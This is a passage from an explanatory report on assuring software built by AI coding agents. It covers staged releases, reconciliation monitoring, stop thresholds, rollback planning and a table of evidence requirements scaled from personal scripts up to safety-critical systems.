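| 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

If the team kept the release at 1% for a month, it would miss this fault more than a third of the time, so it should expand the release only after enough payments have gone through, not after a fixed number of days. The first users should also be similar to the rest.

Staging helps only if somebody notices the failure. For payments, the service could compare its own receipts with the bank's list every night and alert the developer to any difference. Sion and April suggest turning each incident into a new guarantee or an open question in the contract, so the verifier checks for it in later versions.

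The team should decide in advance what will stop the release. The Kitchen Loop has automatic limits like this. If more than ten changes are waiting, its agents start no new work until fewer than five remain. But by default, the loop pauses for regression test failures only after three in a row, and a steady decline in quality only triggers a warning. That may be acceptable while agents are developing a product. For a live payment service, one confirmed double charge should be enough to stop the release.

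Going back to the previous version, called a rollback, stops further damage. It can fail if the new version has stored data in a form the old one can't read, so the team should rehearse it with realistic data before the release. Customers will still need refunds after a rollback, so the team should also keep a list of affected payments.

Agents make these precautions more important because they change software so often. In an experiment by Shukla and colleagues, cited by Roy, models repeatedly revised the same code. The average number of security weaknesses per sample rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Other models may do better, but a team shouldn't assume that approval of one version covers the next.

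### Requirements by consequence of failure

The table below is one way to match the evidence to the possible harm. The safety-critical column draws on the standards, though each industry has its own detailed rules. The experiments support using separate testers and several of the methods, but they don't establish how much testing is enough for each kind of program, so the rest of the table relies on engineering judgement.

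The evidence a program needs can change without anyone editing its code. A personal script that calculates late fees becomes an internal tool when a colleague starts using it, and it needs more evidence once it sends bills to real clients.

| | Personal script | Internal tool | Service holding user data | Safety-critical system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | A clear request to the model | A page of rules that a user has approved | A contract with guarantees and required evidence, approved before coding | Requirements linked to code and tests, plus a separate analysis of hazards | Standards for safety-critical systems, otherwise judgement |
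| **Who tests** | The developer | A colleague, or a model in a fresh context | A verifier the builder can't control, who reports every result | Someone other than the author, with an independent organisation for the highest risks | Standards for safety-critical systems, small experiments for the rest |
| **Methods** | A few real cases with known answers | Tests from the rules, plus static analysis | Held-out and property-based tests, fuzzing, seeded faults and security tests | The methods and coverage its standard requires, with proofs where practical | Experiments and standards |
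| **Review** | Check any command that deletes or sends something | Read changes that affect shared data or passwords | Read the code for payments, permissions and deletion, and see each feature run | Independent review of requirements, design, code and tests | Standards for safety-critical systems, otherwise judgement |
| **Staged release** | Try it on copies of the files | One small team first | 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Simulation and supervised trials before approval for normal use | Judgement |
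| **Monitoring** | Look at the output | Error alerts and a named person to contact | Automatic comparison with outside records, such as the bank's | Continuous fault detection and investigation of every incident | Judgement, with industry rules for safety-critical systems |
| **Rollback** | Keep a backup | Keep the previous version and its data | Rehearse the rollback and plan how to repair damaged records | A safe state or backup system that works without the faulty software | Judgement, with industry rules for safety-critical systems |
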